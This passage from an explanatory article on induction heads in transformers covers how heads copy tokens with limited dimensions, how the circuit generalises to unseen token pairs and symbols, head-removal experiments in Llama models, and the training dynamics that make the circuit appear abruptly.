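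The evidence is thinner outside GPT-2 Small. In GPT-2 Medium, the QK test singled out two of the three heads that most strongly suppressed the correct name, but the researchers did not trace the mechanism in detail. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) later turned their ablation into a score and used it with a copying score to track heads through training and across model sizes.

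### How a small head can identify one token among many

GPT-2 Small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, but each head passes information through only 64 dimensions. A head's matrix $M$ can therefore have at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues, while the identity matrix for 50,000 tokens has 50,000, so no single head can always add 1 to the attended token's logit and 0 to every other.

Copying only requires B's entry to be the largest in its column. In principle, two dimensions are enough. If 50,000 tokens are represented by unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, and each token's score is the dot product of its vector with B's, then B scores 1 and every other token scores less. But the scores of B's nearest neighbours are lower by less than one hundred-millionth, so the head would have to multiply its output by more than a billion to give B a useful lead.

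Token vectors can overlap much less when there are more dimensions. Among 50,000 random directions in 64 dimensions, most are nearly perpendicular to B's, and the closest typically has a dot product of about 0.5 with it. If the head multiplies these dot products by 20, B's logit rises by 20 and its closest rival's by about 10. If all logits were equal beforehand, B would then receive more than 99 per cent of the probability. In real embeddings, related tokens tend to have similar vectors, so the gap between B and its closest rivals tends to be smaller.

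The suppressing head in GPT-2 Small shows that a real head can be this selective. It has only 64 dimensions, yet for most tokens, the attended token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most, out of about 50,000. Lowering logits instead of raising them changes only the sign of the matrix, not the number of dimensions it needs. However, the result doesn't show that the head can single out one token, or that copying heads are equally precise.

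An informal experiment on a two-layer model with 32-dimensional heads and no feed-forward blocks found signs of this imprecision. It compared prompts of the form "A B … A" with shuffled versions of the same tokens. The original order made B more likely for almost every token tested, but the size of the increase varied widely. The log-odds of tokens with unembedding vectors close to B's also rose, by roughly half as much as B's. A head that writes a compressed version of B would have this effect. But compression alone doesn't easily explain why the increase was much smaller for B's nearest neighbour than for B, yet almost the same for the nearest neighbour and the fifteenth.

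Several heads can also combine their outputs. If four heads all write B and make unrelated errors, B's signal grows fourfold while the typical error only doubles, so together they distinguish tokens about as well as one head with 256 dimensions. In GPT-2 Small, the three heads that copy "John" share the copying, but we would have to compare what each one writes for similar names to know whether they also correct one another's errors.

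Later layers could sharpen the result by strengthening B or weakening competing tokens, but this has the weakest direct evidence. In copy suppression, a later head revises what earlier heads copied, but it lowers the copied token's score instead of separating it from similar tokens. In the two-layer model, B already scored higher than similar tokens even though no layer followed the induction heads.

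### Giving a model a separate copy module

The unembedding has a similar limit, because it must produce tens of thousands of logits from a residual vector with far fewer dimensions. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, tested what happens when a model can bypass it. They added a module that scores all earlier positions and assigns probability directly to the tokens found there:

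$$p(v)=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v)+\lambda\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha(\tau)$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary prediction, $\alpha(\tau)$ is the weight the module gives to position $\tau$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the prediction that the model assigns to copying at that point. If $\lambda$ is 0.8 and the module puts 0.9 of its weight on B's position, B's predicted probability is at least 0.72, no matter how similar its embedding is to those of other tokens.

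The module only has to pick a position, because the text already determines which token is there. This is a much smaller task than choosing from the whole vocabulary. In models with 135 million weights, reducing the module's queries and keys from 576 dimensions to 64 hardly changed the results.

Godey and Artzi then gave models with 1.7 billion weights a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. They counted a head as an induction head if, during the repeat, it gave on average more than 0.3 of its attention to the token that induction would copy. At a total length of 128 tokens, the models with the module had 4 such heads, while ordinary models had 13 to 15.

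The models with fewer induction heads copied better. Those with the module and full attention in some or all layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length. Ordinary models got worse as the repeat moved further away. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention in every layer had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 expected from uniform guessing, although it had trained on contexts twice as long.

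Godey and Artzi conclude that the module takes over copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. Their result shows that a model with another route to the output can copy accurately without a dozen induction heads. But the count of induction heads depends on the threshold of 0.3 and measures only where heads attend, not how much each one raises the logit of B, so it doesn't establish how much each head contributes in an ordinary model.

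It is also unclear why ordinary models develop so many copying heads. They might need several heads to specify the token precisely. Alternatively, the unembedding might make copying hard to learn, because the training signal must pass back through it to reach the heads. Godey and Artzi found that over 99 per cent of the signal's magnitude is lost in the unembedding.

Results on a simpler task support the second explanation. Godey and Artzi trained models with a 576-dimensional residual stream on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With about 512,000 possible symbols, the ordinary model reached 34 per cent accuracy, while the model with the module solved the task. They argue that such models can represent simple patterns like this one, so the failure comes from training.

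Two further experiments with 135-million-weight models support the same explanation. When Godey and Artzi stopped the module's training signal from reaching the rest of the model, only about a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. When they trained models on individual bytes, so that the vocabulary (257 entries) was smaller than the number of dimensions, the module did not improve the loss, although the model still used it to copy. Neither experiment counted induction heads, so the link between the unembedding and the 13 to 15 heads in the larger models remains an inference. Counting the heads in byte-level models with and without the module would test this link. If the unembedding is the cause, the two counts should be roughly equal.

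## Why the rule works on token pairs never seen together

An induction circuit matches A with an earlier record of A and then copies the token at that position, B. Neither step uses "A B" as a unit. The model must learn to match A and to copy B, but it can learn the two from different texts.

### Counting what the model has to learn

With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, an induction circuit needs 64 associations to match each token with its own record, and another 64 to turn each attended token into a prediction of the same token. A model could instead store a separate response for each case of the form "B followed A earlier and A has returned, so predict B", but it would need an entry for every ordered pair, or 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. For 50,000 tokens, the circuit needs 100,000 associations and the pair table needs 2.5 billion entries.

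*Birth of a Transformer* gives "association" an exact meaning by writing a weight matrix as a sum of outer products:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_{ij}\,y_j x_i^\top$$

Here $x_i$ is an input vector, $y_j$ is an output vector and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between them. The outer product $y_j x_i^\top$ is a matrix that turns $x_i$ into $y_j$. If the inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the outputs are too, then $y_j^\top W x_i=\alpha_{ij}$, which is 0 for any pair that $W$ does not link.

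The induction circuit contains two such memories:

$$W_{\text{match}}=\sum_k r_k e_k^\top,\qquad W_{\text{copy}}=\sum_k u_k e_k^\top$$

Token $k$ has embedding $e_k$, unembedding vector $u_k$, and a record $r_k$ that the previous-token head writes for it. Suppose the prompt contains "A C … A", and C never followed A in training. The matching score at C's position is $r_A^\top W_{\text{match}}e_A=1$, which comes entirely from the term for A. The head then raises C's logit by $u_C^\top W_{\text{copy}}e_C=1$, which comes entirely from the term for C. No term involves both tokens, so the model can learn the term for A from repeats of "A B" and the term for C from repeats of "D C".

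The previous-token head doesn't need to learn anything about individual tokens. It attends by position, and in the simplified model of *Birth of a Transformer* it writes its records with a random matrix that training never changes.

Just 64 of the 4,096 pairs can show every token once as a cue and once as an answer, but training on only those pairs would give each cue a single fixed answer. A bigram table with 64 entries would then fit the data as well as the circuit does, with half as many associations. The circuit has an advantage when a cue's answer changes from text to text, because a bigram table makes the same prediction every time the cue appears.

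*Birth of a Transformer* also gives evidence that models learn the matching step token by token. The researchers trained two-layer models on sequences built from a set of 65 characters. In each sequence, a few cue characters always preceded the same answer character, and the answers changed from one sequence to the next. When every sequence used the same cues, the model predicted over 99 per cent of the repeated answers correctly, but its induction head was active only for those cues, apparently because it had learned the matching terms only for them. When the cues changed too, accuracy was 95 per cent and the head responded to any repeated character. One-layer models reached about 55 per cent.

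### Limits of the counting argument

The counting argument is about what the model must learn from the data, and is of little use for working out how much the weights can store. With 64 tokens and 64 dimensions, the embeddings can all be perpendicular, and a 64 × 64 matrix then has room for every entry of the pair table. A small model could therefore memorise all the pairs, and the argument shows only that it doesn't have to.

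When there are more tokens than dimensions, the embeddings can't all be perpendicular, so each association also responds a little to other tokens. For random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, the typical dot product is about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.13 for 64 dimensions and 0.03 for 1,024. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) cites a result by Nichani and colleagues on how many associations such a memory can hold. With random embeddings, a sum of outer products retrieves $n$ associations reliably when

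$$d^2\gg n(\log n)^4$$

Capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights, $d^2$, so doubling the dimension makes room for nearly four times as many associations. Trained embeddings aren't random, though, and the overlap between related tokens makes it harder to match or copy one without affecting the other.

The argument also relies on linearity. Given the sum of two inputs, a linear memory returns the sum of their outputs. *Birth of a Transformer* points out that such a memory therefore can't learn a separate output for a particular combination of tokens. This helps with copying, because what the memory has learned about A and C separately still applies when they first occur together. Feed-forward blocks aren't linear and can learn responses to particular combinations, so a full language model may treat familiar pairs differently from new ones even if its induction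 heads don't.

Finally, a model can pass a test on new pairs without matching tokens. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) describes training sequences with $\ell$ irrelevant tokens, then a cue and its answer, then another $\ell$ irrelevant tokens and the cue again. The answer is always at position $\ell+2$, and the second cue is at position $2\ell+3$. A model can calculate the answer's position from the second cue's position and reach 100 per cent accuracy in training. It would also succeed on unseen pairs if it could copy the answer token, but it would fail if the spacing changed.

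### A small model that learns to copy

Song and colleagues varied the spacing between the two copies of each repeated segment by placing them at random positions. They filled the gaps with random tokens and used new sequences at every training step. The segments had 10 to 19 tokens in training and 25 in the test. In training, the 64 tokens of the vocabulary followed a power law, so a few were much more common than the rest, while in the test all tokens were equally common.

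Song and colleagues' main model had two layers with one attention head each and no feed-forward blocks. It learned in two phases. At first it learned which tokens were common and predicted the most common one regardless of the sequence. This reduced the error on sequences like those in training, but not on the test with equally common tokens. Around step 2,000, the error fell sharply on both. It ended up lower on the test with longer segments, which they attribute to the stronger signal from a longer repeat.

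A one-layer model did not reach the second phase within 20,000 steps. On both kinds of sequence, its token probabilities almost exactly matched the token frequencies in the training data. Larger models, with up to eight layers and eight heads per layer, showed the same sharp transition as the two-layer model.

Song and colleagues tracked the product of the second layer's QK matrix and the first layer's OV matrix during the transition. Their diagonal score measures how far the product's average diagonal entry exceeds the average of all its entries, in units of the entries' standard deviation. The diagonal score rose sharply as the error fell. A strong diagonal makes the product resemble a multiple of the identity matrix, which gives high scores to pairs of similar vectors. The counting argument predicts this, because if 64 embeddings are perpendicular unit vectors in 64 dimensions, then $\sum_k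 e_k e_k^\top$, which matches every token with itself, is exactly the identity matrix.

Their second measure, the subspace-matching score, compares the directions that the first head writes most strongly with those that the second head reads most strongly. If the columns of $V$ are the ten main writing directions and the columns of $U$ the ten main reading directions, the score is

$$\sigma_{\max}(U^\top V)$$

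where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. This equals the cosine of the angle between the two most closely aligned vectors that one can choose from the two subspaces, so a single shared direction is enough for a score of 1. The baseline is also high, since two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space typically score about 0.7. However, Song and colleagues found similar results with a version that averages over all ten directions.

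Two further measurements tested each head's role separately. On completely random tokens, the first head attended mostly to the previous position, so its attention did not depend on which tokens were there. The measurement for the second head removed all positional information and checked whether each token's best match was the token itself. Both measures rose during the transition.

### Why the variety of repeats matters

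In another version of the experiment, the repeated segments came from a fixed pool of patterns instead of being new each time. The model learned the rule more slowly with 750 patterns in the pool than with 1,000, and with fewer than about 740 it did not learn the rule within 20,000 steps. With small pools, it memorised the patterns instead. It made few errors on them, but neither head's attention followed the repeats in new sequences.

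The counting argument doesn't predict this threshold. A pool of 100 patterns contains between 1,000 and 1,900 tokens, so each of the 64 distinct tokens appears 16 to 30 times on average. Most tokens therefore occur both as cues and as answers, yet the model still memorised the patterns. Showing each token in both roles makes the general rule possible, but training can produce another solution that fits the same data. The figure of 740 also applies only to this model and number of steps. With longer training, the model might have learned the rule from a smaller pool.

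### Tests that come close to holding out pairs

In the main experiment, every pair had probably appeared in training before the transition. Each training step used 50 sequences, so 2,000 steps supplied 100,000 repeated segments with an average of 13.5 neighbouring pairs each. That is about 330 examples for each of the 4,096 pairs.

The fixed pools provide indirect evidence about unseen pairs. If the patterns average 14.5 tokens, 750 of them contain about 10,000 neighbouring pairs, many of them duplicates. Even if all tokens were equally common, random sampling would miss about 8 per cent of the 4,096 possible pairs, and a power-law distribution would miss more. Those pairs could still occur in the random filler, but never as part of a planted repeat. The test sequences contain all pairs equally often, and the model still generalised well after enough training. This suggests it could copy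 pairs it had never been trained to copy. But Song and colleagues did not report accuracy on those pairs separately, so the model could have failed on some of them.

Yin and Wang (2025), in *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, tested transformers on familiar tokens arranged in longer chains that never occurred in training. Each chain is a series of letters, and each letter has a number that depends on the previous letter's number. If B is always A plus 1, for example, "A=110" implies "B=111". The training sequences contained short pieces of a chain mixed with unrelated letters. At test time, the model saw worked examples of the whole chain with other numbers, then had to write out the chain with the correct letters and numbers.

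The table gives percentages for chains of five letters after training on pieces of up to three, using the best number of worked examples for each model. The second column measures whether the model followed the order of letters in sequences like those in training.

| Layers and heads per layer | Letter order, pieces with unrelated letters | Letter order, full chains | Full chains with all letters and numbers correct |
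|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 3 heads | 100 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 87.0 | 76.8 | 76.6 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 13.8 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| 1 layer, 1 head | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

The two-layer model with two heads scored 100 per cent on complete chains that were new to it, but two neighbouring letters of a chain can occur together in a training piece, so the score does not measure accuracy on held-out pairs. The one-layer model with two heads got the order of most full chains right, so the test is partly solvable without a full induction circuit. However, that model rarely followed the order when unrelated letters were mixed in.

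Yin and Wang found that success also depended on the length of the training pieces. Accuracy was low when the pieces were shorter than about 0.3 of the full chain and approached 100 per cent at that length. Models the size of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large showed the same pattern.

In a three-layer model, some heads behaved like an induction circuit built around commas. In the first layer, each comma attended to the two preceding letters of the chain. In the second layer, the comma after a letter attended to an earlier comma associated with the letter due next. These attention patterns don't establish how much each head contributes. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) studied a small transformer trained on a different relational task and found that removing a head with little induction-like attention did more damage than removing any other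 second-layer head.

None of these studies withholds particular pairs from training and then reports accuracy on those pairs. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) argues that induction heads should let models complete patterns outside the range of their training data, but leaves the test to future work. A direct test with 64 tokens could withhold 400 of the 4,096 pairs from training while still showing every token as both cue and answer. A model that had learned a general rule should be about as accurate on the withheld pairs as on the trained ones, while a model that had learned a table of pairs should do no better than chance on the withheld pairs, or 1 in 64.

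### Removing induction heads from large models

Song and colleagues also tested whether large language models use induction heads when a prompt contains unusual combinations of symbols. They ranked each model's heads by how strongly each head attended to the token to be copied in repeated strings of 25 random tokens. They then removed the top heads by setting their attention weights to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

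In one task, models completed sentences such as "Anna and Matthew went to the station. Anna gave a basketball to". A second version replaced the names with strings such as "&^" and "#$". Another task gave examples of objects and their categories, labeled with either ordinary category names or arbitrary symbols. When the prompts used symbols, removing 50 induction heads lowered accuracy much more than removing 50 random heads, but the models were much less affected when the prompts used ordinary names and categories.

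Song and colleagues suggest that the models can rely on memorised knowledge for ordinary prompts but need induction heads for unfamiliar ones. The results fit this explanation but don't prove that the tested combinations were absent from training. The researchers chose arbitrary symbols to make that likely, but did not check.

The largest models in these tests had 70 billion weights. Song and colleagues gave them school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset, along with ten worked solutions. A second set of problems used random numbers and replaced the names and objects with symbols. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The removed heads make up about 5 per cent of each model's heads.

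| Model and questions | Heads removed | Intact model | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, ordinary | 50 | 11 | 1 | 7 |
| Llama 2 7B, symbols | 50 | 29 | 8 | 16 |
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary | 250 | 59 | 1 | 50 |
| Llama 2 70B, symbols | 250 | 87 | 10 | 76 |
| Llama 3 70B, ordinary | 250 | 89 | 51 | 87 |
| Llama 3 70B, symbols | 250 | 96 | 51 | 94 |

Induction heads matter for ordinary questions here too. Song and colleagues think this may be because a model has to copy intermediate results into later steps of its solution. The symbol questions aren't harder overall, because their templates came from questions that Llama 2 7B had answered correctly.

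Llama 3 70B lost almost no accuracy when Song and colleagues removed its top 100 induction heads. When they removed 150, its accuracy on the symbol questions fell to 61 per cent, compared with 98 per cent when they removed 150 random heads. This may mean that many heads can do the same job, but removing heads by setting their attention to zero can also disrupt a model in other ways. With 100 prompts per task, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

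### The common bridge hypothesis

A large model has many previous-token heads and many induction heads. If each pair of heads used its own way of representing the previous token, nine previous-token heads and seven induction heads would need 63 separate arrangements. Song and colleagues propose that they share one. Their common bridge representation hypothesis holds that the earlier heads write their results into a small subspace of the residual stream and that the later heads read from the same subspace. In the ideal case, every relevant earlier head $j$ and later head $k$ would satisfy

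$$\mathcal V=\operatorname{span}(W_{OV,j})=\operatorname{span}(W_{QK,k}^\top)$$

The span of a matrix is the set of all vectors it can produce. The first equality means that the earlier head writes only into the bridge $\mathcal V$, and the second means that the later head's keys depend only on what is in the bridge. This would extend the counting argument from tokens to heads. A record of A in the bridge would mean the same thing whichever previous-token head wrote it and whichever token stands next to A.

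In GPT-2 and a range of other models, the writing directions of the ten strongest previous-token heads and the reading directions of the ten strongest induction heads were much better aligned than those of random heads. Song and colleagues then tested whether induction heads read from the same subspace by exchanging their QK matrices with one another. The probability of the correct token fell only slightly, as expected if they do, but it fell a lot when the matrices were replaced with those of random other heads. Exchanging the OV matrices of previous-token heads gave similar results.

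The exchange test is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had already selected heads with high diagonal scores, and heads chosen for matching weights are likely to be interchangeable. The random heads mostly don't perform induction, so their matrices should fail when exchanged even if no common bridge exists. Exchanging induction heads with similar attention patterns but low diagonal scores would be a better comparison.

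In another test, Song and colleagues estimated the bridge from the main reading directions of the induction heads. They then changed the QK matrices of a quarter of all heads so that these heads could use either only the bridge or everything except the bridge. The bridge had 50 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 and about 5 per cent of the dimensions in the other models. Using only the bridge reduced copying accuracy slightly, while removing it reduced accuracy heavily.

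The damage from removing the bridge isn't surprising, since the bridge consists of the directions that the induction heads use most. The result with only the bridge is more informative, because it shows that a few directions contain most of what these heads need to copy. The evidence that the previous-token heads write into the same directions comes mainly from the comparison of weights and the exchange test. Song and colleagues call the hypothesis a conjecture. They also say that other mechanisms may exist and that they can't explain how the bridge forms during training.

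### Tokens that never occurred in training

The counting argument doesn't cover a token that never appeared as a cue or an answer, because neither memory contains a term for it. Boix-Adserà and colleagues study this case with template tasks. A template is a string that can contain ordinary tokens and wildcards. A substitution map assigns each wildcard a different token that doesn't already occur in the template. The template ααβST therefore matches QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S.

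Training examples fill the wildcards with some tokens, and test examples fill them with tokens that never occur in training. The model has to learn which positions must contain the same token. In the simplest version, each template's label is a number, so the model never has to output an unseen token.

The theorem about wide transformers by Boix-Adserà and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, covers this version. With probability at least $1-\delta-e^{-cn}$, the model's error on any string that matches a template is at most

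$$C\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}}+C\sqrt{\frac1\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $c$ and $C$ are constants that depend on the task and the model, and $\rho$ measures the variety of the substitutions. It equals 1 divided by the highest probability, over all templates and tokens, that a template's wildcards include a particular token. For the template αβ with 64 equally likely tokens, each token appears with probability 2/64, so $\rho$ is 32. More examples of the same few tokens shrink the first term but not the second. To make the second term ten times smaller, $\rho$ must be 100 times larger.

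The proof works because attention compares the tokens within a string. AA and BB share no tokens, but in both, the first token matches the second, unlike in BC. A transformer can therefore group AA with BB and separate both from BC. An ordinary fully connected network, which has no attention, can't use this similarity, and Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that it fails on unseen tokens however much data it gets.

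Copying is harder because the model must also output the unseen token. In the simplest copying task, the model trains on examples such as A → A, B → B and C → C, and the test is D → D. With only one input token, all the attention goes to that token, so the head's OV matrix determines the output. Early in training, the updates to this matrix are roughly sums of terms $e_k e_k^\top$ for the tokens in the training data. As the embedding dimension grows, D's embedding becomes nearly perpendicular to the embeddings of the training tokens, so these updates have almost no effect on D. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that in the limit of infinite dimension, the loss on D does not improve at first, even while the training loss falls.

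Overlap between embeddings can help here. If the terms for $n$ training tokens have equal strength and the embeddings are random vectors of length 1, their combined contribution to D's own logit is on average

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}(e_k^\top e_D)^2\approx\frac nd$$

With 1,000 training tokens and 64 dimensions, the estimate for a token that never occurred in training is about 15.6, compared with 16.6 for one that did. With a million dimensions, the two values are 0.001 and 1.001. The estimate leaves out the updates that lower the logits of tokens that are never correct answers, but it shows why the proof needs a large embedding dimension. With few dimensions, learning to copy many tokens comes close to learning the identity matrix, which copies every token.

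Boix-Adserà and colleagues add the identity matrix directly. In their repair, each head has one extra trainable number $b$, and $W_V W_O^\top$ becomes

$$W_V W_O^\top+bI$$

The identity matrix $I$ leaves every vector unchanged, so this term passes on the attended token's embedding multiplied by $b$. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the term adds $b\lVert e_D\rVert^2$ to D's logit. Training on A, B and C increases $b$, which immediately helps the model copy D because $b$ applies to all tokens. Copying then requires learning one shared number instead of a separate association for each token. With this change, the loss on D improves at the start of training, even as the dimension grows without limit.

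### From the theorems to trained models

The first theorem covers a one-layer transformer of infinite width. Training changes only the last layer, in infinitely small steps, and leaves all other weights at their random initial values. Language models have many layers of finite width, and training changes all of them. The copying theorem covers a model with one attention layer, no feed-forward block and a single input token, and it describes only the start of training. The copying theorem doesn't imply that language models can't repeat an invented name. A tokenizer usually splits a new name into familiar tokens, so repeating it requires copying a new combination of tokens, which the counting argument covers.

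Boix-Adserà and colleagues also report some evidence from an ordinary language model. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text with $bI$ and a similar identity term in the QK circuit, which added 288 parameters to the model's 117 million. The added terms lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 64.00 to 60.46 on a small dataset and from 16.83 to 16.40 on a larger one. Some heads in the original GPT-2 also have weight matrices with strong diagonals, so ordinary training may produce something similar without the extra terms.

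The identity term isn't enough when a prompt contains several unseen tokens. Lazić and colleagues trained ten-layer models to solve logic problems with rules such as "If A then B", using between 150 and 9,600 different symbols. The models had to write out their reasoning, which meant copying symbols from the problem. Standard models failed when a problem contained even one unseen symbol. They had learned never to output it, so they left it out or wrote a familiar symbol instead.

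Lazić and colleagues then added separate heads that output the embedding of the attended token directly, which has much the same effect as $bI$. With enough different symbols in training, these models could handle one unseen symbol. Models trained on 600 or 2,400 symbols gained this ability early in training but later lost it, and only the model trained on 9,600 kept it. When all the symbols in a problem were unseen, the models failed no matter how many symbols they had trained on. The collapse of unseen embeddings, described in the first section, helps explain this, because a head can't copy the right symbol if the model can hardly tell the symbols apart.

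Freezing the embeddings at their random initial values kept the symbols distinct, and all the models generalised to unseen symbols. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked if the model had the copying heads or enough variety in its data. Resetting them only during the first 10,000 steps worked for models with copying heads, except with the fewest symbols. In these models, the embeddings of unseen symbols became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, but the heads apparently attended sharply enough to distinguish them.

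In a released model, the collapse slowed later training but did not prevent it. Lazić and colleagues trained the smallest Gemma 3 model on similar logic problems. It reached about 90 per cent accuracy in under 500 steps when the symbols were letters or adjectives, but needed about 5,000 steps when they were the model's reserved, unused tokens.

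## How training data and gradient descent produce the circuit

The two-layer model trained by Song and colleagues abruptly learned to copy. Induction heads appear just as suddenly in models trained on ordinary text. This seems to happen mainly because the parts of the circuit depend on one another. A record of the previous token doesn't improve predictions until a later head reads it, and that head can't find the right position without the record.

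### Why the change is abrupt

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, use a toy model to show what happens when several parts are useful only together. In its simplest form, three numbers must multiply to 1, and the loss is

$$\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$$

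Gradient descent then raises $a$ at the rate $bc(1-abc)$. Each of the three variables hardly changes while the other two are close to zero.

If all three start at 0.01, they need about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. They spend 90 of those units getting to 0.1, where their product is only 0.001 and the loss has barely changed. If $c$ is fixed at 1, $a$ and $b$ reach 0.5 in about 4 units, again after a slow start. If $b$ and $c$ are both fixed at 1, $a$ reaches 0.5 in 0.7 units and the loss falls smoothly from the start.

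Researchers can test whether parts of a real circuit depend on each other by holding some parts at their finished state throughout training and watching how the model learns the rest. Singh and colleagues call this clamping. If the loss still plateaus and then drops, the rest probably contains at least two parts that depend on each other.

### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

Each training sequence contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The model had to give that character's label. There were 50 characters and 5 labels, and the pairing of characters with labels changed at random from one sequence to the next.

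The model first plateaued for a long time at 50 per cent accuracy by splitting its prediction between the two labels in the sequence. Its accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed. Singh and colleagues then clamped different parts of the circuit in a model with only one active head in its second layer.

| Fixed from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
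| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smoothly |

Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer's record of the previous token, the matching step and the copying step. Earlier explanations focused on the first two because copying looked easy, but copying can also cause the delay. When the experimenters increased the number of labels, the model took much longer to learn copying but learned matching just as quickly. When they increased the number of characters, the model took longer to learn matching but not copying.

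Any one of the model's eight second-layer heads could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. After all eight were trained together, the strongest head reached about 98 per cent accuracy with the others switched off, and the other seven reached about the same accuracy without it.

### Why the output comes first

Clamping separates the parts but doesn't show which one the model learns first. *Birth of a Transformer* studied that order a year earlier, using the Shakespeare-like character sequences from the previous section. To make each matrix easy to interpret, the researchers froze the embeddings and several other matrices at random values. They trained only three matrices, one for attending to the previous token, one for matching and one for the output, and didn't start training some of them until step 300.

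Training the two attention matrices without the output matrix achieved nothing. But the output matrix learned to turn each attended token into a prediction of the same token, even when attention was spread almost evenly over the text. It could do this because, when a cue returns, the right answer is always somewhere in the text, while any other given token may be missing. A model at this stage predicts tokens that are in the text but can't single out the right one. The 50 per cent plateau in Singh and colleagues' experiments looks like the same stage.

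Once the output works, attending to the right position reduces the loss, so the attention matrices start to get a useful training signal. The matching matrix was easier to learn before the previous-token matrix than after it, although training them together worked better still. The previous-token matrix learned early positions much faster than later ones, probably because the first occurrence of a cue is usually early.

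The paper also proves that three gradient steps can build the circuit, one each on the output matrix, the matching matrix and the previous-token matrix. The proof assumes unlimited data and prescribes the order of the steps, so it doesn't establish whether ordinary training, which updates all the matrices at once, would follow that order.

### A model with three parameters that matter

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* closes much of this gap. Each of its sequences lists $N$ items, each followed by its label, and ends by repeating one of the items. Items, labels and position markers are random $D$-dimensional vectors. The model has two attention layers and a final linear layer, and it stores each layer's output in separate coordinates instead of adding it to the existing vector.

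This model has $28D^2$ weights. The paper proves that training can change them in only 19 independent ways, however large $D$ is. The proof requires that all weights start at zero, that each update averages over all possible data, and that rotating the items, labels or position markers leaves the data distribution unchanged. In experiments with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the trained weights had the predicted structure, and only three of the 19 parameters became large:

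- $\alpha$ makes each label attend to the item before it.
- $\beta$ makes the final item match that record.
- $\gamma$ turns the label found there into the prediction.

When the researchers let only these three parameters change, the circuit formed slightly sooner. Gautam Reddy had proposed a model with the same three parameters in 2023, but he specified the attention scores directly. The newer work shows how gradient descent produces them.

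For the three-parameter version, the paper proves that $\gamma$ always reaches 0.5 first, then $\beta$, then $\alpha$. The times needed are

$$T_\gamma=\Theta(N),\qquad T_\beta=\Theta(N^2),\qquad T_\alpha=\Theta(N^2)$$

where $\Theta(N^2)$ means that, for large $N$, the time grows at the same rate as $N^2$. With ten times as many pairs in the text, the output takes roughly ten times as long to learn and the whole circuit roughly a hundred times as long. Training runs with different values of $N$ followed the quadratic curve.

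Untrained attention explains both the order and the delay. At the final item, it averages all $2N+1$ vectors in the sequence, only one of which is the correct label, so the signal for $\gamma$ shrinks as $1/N$. The signal for $\beta$ is weaker because it depends on a record that the first layer hasn't yet learned to make.

Even so, untrained attention already carries a weak signal about which item goes with which label. At the third label, it averages six vectors, so the third item makes up one sixth of the result. At the fourth label, that item's share falls to one eighth. At the first two labels its share is zero, because attention can't reach later positions. Each item therefore has its largest share at its own label, and the matching step can learn from this. The signal shrinks as $1/N^2$. Once matching and output are in place, the signal for $\alpha$ becomes strong and the previous-token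 head forms quickly.

The timing proof also assumes that all the vectors are perpendicular, that training proceeds in infinitely small steps, and that the final item always repeats the last pair. The model can't exploit this last regularity because its position markers are random. It receives a training signal only at the end of each sequence, whereas a language model receives one at every token.

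### Predicting when induction heads appear in ordinary training

In ordinary text, longer contexts bring induction heads sooner, at least when time is measured in weight updates. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with 50 to 350 million weights on a billion tokens of web text. They also analysed six models from the openly released Pythia family, the largest with 6.9 billion weights. In each model, they tracked how strongly the best head attended to the correct position in repeated random tokens, and took the first bend in that curve as the point of emergence. Their formula for the number of updates is

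$$U=e^{13.26}\,B^{-0.37}\,C^{-0.62}$$

Here $B$ is the number of sequences in each update and $C$ is the length of each sequence in tokens. For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For 128 sequences of the same length, it gives about 1,300 updates but 170 million tokens. Larger batches therefore need fewer updates but more text.

Across 35 models, the predicted and observed numbers of training tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This figure overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the factor $B\times C$, which varies enormously between the models. A harder test fitted the formula to 28 models at a time and predicted the number of updates for the other seven. The formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation, still a good result for two variables known before training starts.

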